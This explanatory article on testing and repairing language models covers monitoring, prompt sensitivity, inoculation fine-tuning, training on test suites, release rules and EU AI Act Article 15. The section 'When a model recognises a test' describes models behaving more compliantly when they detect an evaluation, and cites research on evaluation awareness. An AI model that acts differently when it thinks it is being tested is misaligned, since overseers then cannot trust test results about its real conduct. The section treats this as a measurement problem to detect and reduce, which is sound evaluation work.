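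A small rollout stage can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 conversations is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. It takes about 3,000 conversations to raise that to 95%, and someone still has to recognise the fault when it occurs.

Monitoring continues the same checks after the full release, since customers and products change, and this distribution shift can make old results out of date. In its report on the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI commits to monitoring after launch. It also cautions against direct comparison with most scores in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The shop would have the same problem if it replaced its grader halfway through the year. It could regrade a saved sample of old conversations with the new grader to tell whether the agent or the grader had changed.

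OpenAI also reports results on a set called "Production Benchmarks with Challenging Prompts". Such a set is useful for comparing versions, but like a search for failures, it can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Test conversations often contain clues that they are tests, such as a customer called "Test User" or an implausibly neat request. If a model responds to those clues by following the rules more carefully, its test score will be too high.

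Suppose the shop's agent follows the refund policy 98% of the time when the conversation looks like a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If 60% of the shop's test conversations look like tests to the agent, it will score

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.8%

With real customers, whose conversations contain no such clues, it would follow the policy only 90% of the time. More test conversations of the same kind would make the 94.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 90%.

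Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result.

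The problem is probably small for maths questions, which a model has little reason to answer differently in a test. It matters more for conduct, such as whether an agent asks permission before it deletes a file. The shop can reduce the clues that reveal a test by building tests from real conversations and replacing personal details with realistic ones. It can also compare how often the agent asks for confirmation in tests and in similar real conversations. If the rates still differ after the shop has matched the requests, it should rely on the real conversations.

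## Repairing failures and keeping tests informative

A failed test doesn't show what needs fixing. If the invented shop's chat model labels "Can't say I love it" as positive, the cause may be the test, the prompt, the training data or the model itself. The shop can start with the faults that are cheapest to check:

| Possible fault | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Ask two people to label the review without showing them the old label | Correct the label |
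| Grader | Read the model's full answer | Fix the grader or the answer format |
| Prompt | Spell out what each label means and rerun | Keep the clearer prompt |
| Training data | Train on a few similar reviews and test on others | Add more such reviews |
| Model | See whether that training makes little difference | Try another model, or send such reviews to a person |

A vague prompt can make a model look brittle. "Is this review good?" could refer to the product or to the customer's writing, and two rewordings may favour different readings. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) investigates how much of the sensitivity reported elsewhere is explained by such missing details. Missing details can't explain all of it, because studies with well-specified prompts also found large effects, though often after bigger changes to the prompt.

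### Inoculation

To separate gaps in the training data from weaknesses of the model, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave models a small dose of the problem. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. They fine-tuned each model on a few examples from a challenge set, which is a test set built to expose a weakness. They then retested it on other examples from the challenge set and on the original test set. There are three possible outcomes:

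- The model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original score. The training data probably lacked such examples.
- Neither score changes much. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
- The original score falls. The challenge set conflicts with the ordinary data in some way, for example because it has a different mix of labels.

All three occurred in their experiments, on models older than BERT:

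| Challenge set | Change to the text | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" | 100 examples closed over 90% of one model's gap, and its original score held |
| Spelling | Misspells words | Little change in either score |
| Numbers | Uses sentence pairs about quantities | 100 examples closed one model's whole gap, but its original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence | 400 examples closed about 60% of one model's gap, but its original score fell by 7% |

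Three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the numbers set right, so the result there doesn't mean that the model learned arithmetic from 100 examples. On Adversarial SQuAD, the model could learn to ignore the last sentence, which was always the misleading one.

The same doubt applies to the first outcome, because a model can pass the negation set by ignoring "and false is not true" without handling real negations any better. The second outcome is also uncertain, because fine-tuning on more examples might have worked. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that models learn the quirks of a challenge set. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third outcome for RoBERTa on questions about tables, after fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples.

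The shop should therefore test the inoculated model on phrasings that were not in its training data. If the model was trained on "don't like" and "no longer enjoy", the shop can test it on "can't say I love it".

### Training on more varied examples

If the training data cause a failure, the obvious repair is to add what they lack. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, using either one prompt template per dataset or several. They tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order.

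Training on several templates helped the small models most. With the best training schedule, the score on the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B, but several of the methods significantly lowered the worst-template score for Llama 3.1 8B. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance. Two methods that explicitly reward similar outputs or similar internal representations for equivalent prompts mostly did no better than simply varying the templates.

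The best schedule used only one template in each training step. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, examines why mixing templates in a step can be a problem. Each template would change every parameter, and for 57% of the parameters, at least two templates would push the value in opposite directions. If three templates would change a parameter by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, the average change is only +0.03. Sadrieh's methods average only the changes in the majority direction, which gives +0.25.

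On fully fine-tuned models, these methods nearly halved the variance of a model's results on the same example across templates, with little loss of average accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, so much of the sensitivity to templates remains.

Developers can also add examples only where a model is weak. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) group training examples by meaning and by the model's predictions. In groups where some labels are unusually rare, a language model writes variations of the hardest examples with those labels. On five datasets, the worst subgroup scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than with the best competing method. The largest gain was on company reviews, where the test set has about 1,500 reviews in ten subgroups. If the subgroups were equal in size, 1.5 points would be about two reviews.

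### Changing the prompt or cleaning the text

Changing the prompt takes less upfront work than training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that adding one worked example made models substantially less sensitive to wording. But worked examples make every request longer, while training is done only once. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that four worked examples gave higher average scores than single-template training on only one of their four models, Qwen3 8B.

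Searching for a single better template also has a limit, because a template that corrects the result on one review may cause an error on another. In Sadrieh's tests, the combination of template and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variation in results on individual examples.

If the text is damaged, a model can try to restore it first. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, searched for harmful edits to the instructions of three classification tasks, then compared several repairs on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy:

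| Repair | Drop after letter edits | Drop after word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model rewrites the instruction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| A model trained for the job rewrites it repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewritten versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training to give damaged and clean text similar internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

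A simple rewrite of the instruction removed most of the damage from misspellings but only a quarter of the damage from replaced words, which may leave no obvious mistake to correct, as when a search changes "evaluate the sentiment" to "estimating the emotion". The specially trained model did best on average, but some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, so familiarity may have helped. None of the repairs made much difference when the instruction was unaltered.

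The shop could clean an instruction once and reuse it. Cleaning customers' reviews would take an extra model call for each one, and the model might "correct" dialect or an unusual negation into something the customer didn't mean.

### Combining answers and asking a person

In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, taking a majority vote across versions of a prompt removed only a third of the average relative drop. If five versions were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the vote would be right 99% of the time, but real errors overlap. Using five versions also requires five times as many model calls.

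*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases improves calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. The shop can also use disagreement between answers to decide which reviews a person should read. In the invented typing-error test, the original and misspelt versions got the same label for 910 of 1,000 reviews, and 840 of those labels were right. If the shop ran both versions of every review and its staff correctly labelled the other 90, it would get 930 right, compared with 900 from the original version alone. The remaining 70 would still be mislabelled, because the model gave both versions the same wrong label.

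Agrawal and colleagues, Sadrieh and Štefánik, and Rao and colleagues all tested their repairs on models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so the evidence on larger models is limited.

### Training on a test suite

A team with a CheckList suite has thousands of labelled cases that target its model's weaknesses, so it may want to train on them. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) tried this with BERT and three of CheckList's own suites.

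Fine-tuning BERT on ordinary data and then on the suite alone lowered accuracy on SST-2's film reviews from 91.7% to 82.3%. On SQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of the SQuAD models had learned to answer with the first word, a full stop or nothing at all. Such answers pass invariance tests, and the models still did almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests, so their suite scores looked excellent.

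Mixing ordinary data into the second stage prevented the collapse and brought the figures back to 90.8% and 83.4%. To find out whether the gains carried over to new problems, Luz de Araujo and Roth left out one test at a time, then a whole ability such as negation, then a whole type of test such as all the invariance tests. They combined ordinary performance a and the suite's pass rate s in a single score, their harmonic mean:

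score = 2as / (a + s)

These are the scores out of 100, with ordinary data mixed in:

| Task | No suite training | Tests used in training | Test left out | Ability left out | Type of test left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Even in the second results column, the models had trained only on other cases from the same templates as the test cases. That training was enough to raise every score by about 20 points. In sentiment, much of the gain carried over to abilities left out of training, but in reading almost none did, even when only one test was left out.

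Similar templates can mislead a model. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes the question. A model trained on only one of these patterns may apply that pattern's label to both.

After a team trains a model on a test suite, a high score on that suite may only show that the model has learned the templates. The team can still measure progress by keeping whole abilities and types of test out of training and reporting their scores separately. But if it repeatedly uses those scores to choose between repairs, it will gradually fit the model to the held-out tests too.

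### Deciding whether to release a new version

A repair can break something else, so the shop reruns its regression tests on each new version. Suppose a new version of the invented classifier gains one point overall but loses six on negated reviews. If those reviews make up 4% of the total, the loss lowers the overall score by only 0.24 points, so a gain of about 1.3 points on the other reviews is enough to raise the overall score by one point.

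The shop should decide before the test how large a loss it will accept. Otherwise, someone who wants to release the new version can always argue that negation is rare. Say it sets the limit at 3 points and has collected 400 negated reviews for the purpose. The old version gets 340 right and the new one 316. Behind those totals, 44 answers broke and 20 recovered, so 16% changed. The standard error of the loss is

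√((0.16 − 0.06²) / 400) = 2.0 points

and the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 9.9 points. The decision then depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Block the release if the measured loss is above 3 points | Block |
| Block it only if the whole interval is above 3 points | Release |
| Release it only if the whole interval is below 3 points | Block |

With the second rule, a small test set makes it easier to release a bad version, because the interval is wide. The third rule puts the burden of proof on the new version, which makes sense if a missed complaint could hurt someone, but it needs far more data. With 400 reviews and the same share of changed answers, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one would fail about two times in three. To give such a version an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need about 1,400 reviews.

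Testing more slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. Under the first rule, a harmless new version has about a 7% chance of failing on a slice like this one. With twenty such slices and independent errors, it has a 75% chance of failing at least one. The shop could set limits only for the few slices that matter most, or write into the rule beforehand that any failure will be retested on fresh reviews.

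### How tests age

A test can lose its value even if nobody changes it. Public test items end up in training data, and developers fix the failures that a well-known test reveals. A regression test that every version passes can still catch a future mistake, but it no longer helps choose between models. Testers can keep some items private and regularly add new ones from recent failures. They should report results on the new items separately, so that readers don't mistake a drop in scores caused by harder items for a decline in the model.

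Published failures also go out of date. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often describe current models as less capable than they are, partly because they cite old results without naming the model. His main example is Jia and Liang's misleading sentences from 2017, which later papers used as evidence about "current" systems. These are the F1 scores he gives:

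| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | With the worst misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

Over two years, the shortfall from a perfect score on the altered paragraphs fell from 61 points to 31. Bowman also checked ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half covered only BERT. Developers have good reason to reproduce successful results on each new model but little reason to reproduce failures, so a reader surveying the literature will compare the strengths of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

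Bowman thinks understating what language models can do causes practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who call it incapable, and may ignore their warnings about bias. Underestimating current systems also leaves people less prepared for stronger ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

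The age of a failure isn't evidence that the problem has gone away. XLNet still lost 20 points when Jia and Liang's misleading sentences were added. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compared ordinary and adversarial tests, including Jia and Liang's, and found substantially lower scores on the adversarial versions for question answering and mathematics. The misleading sentences had been public for seven years by then, so any leak into the training data should have made that test easier. Llama 3 is now an old model too, and its results are little evidence about the models of 2026. Anyone who wants to cite or dismiss the 2017 failure when discussing a new model needs to rerun the test on that model.

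### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. The article also covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs to cause mistakes.

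The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test.

High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Article 15 would apply to a tool that ranked the shop's job applicants but not to the shop's review classifier.
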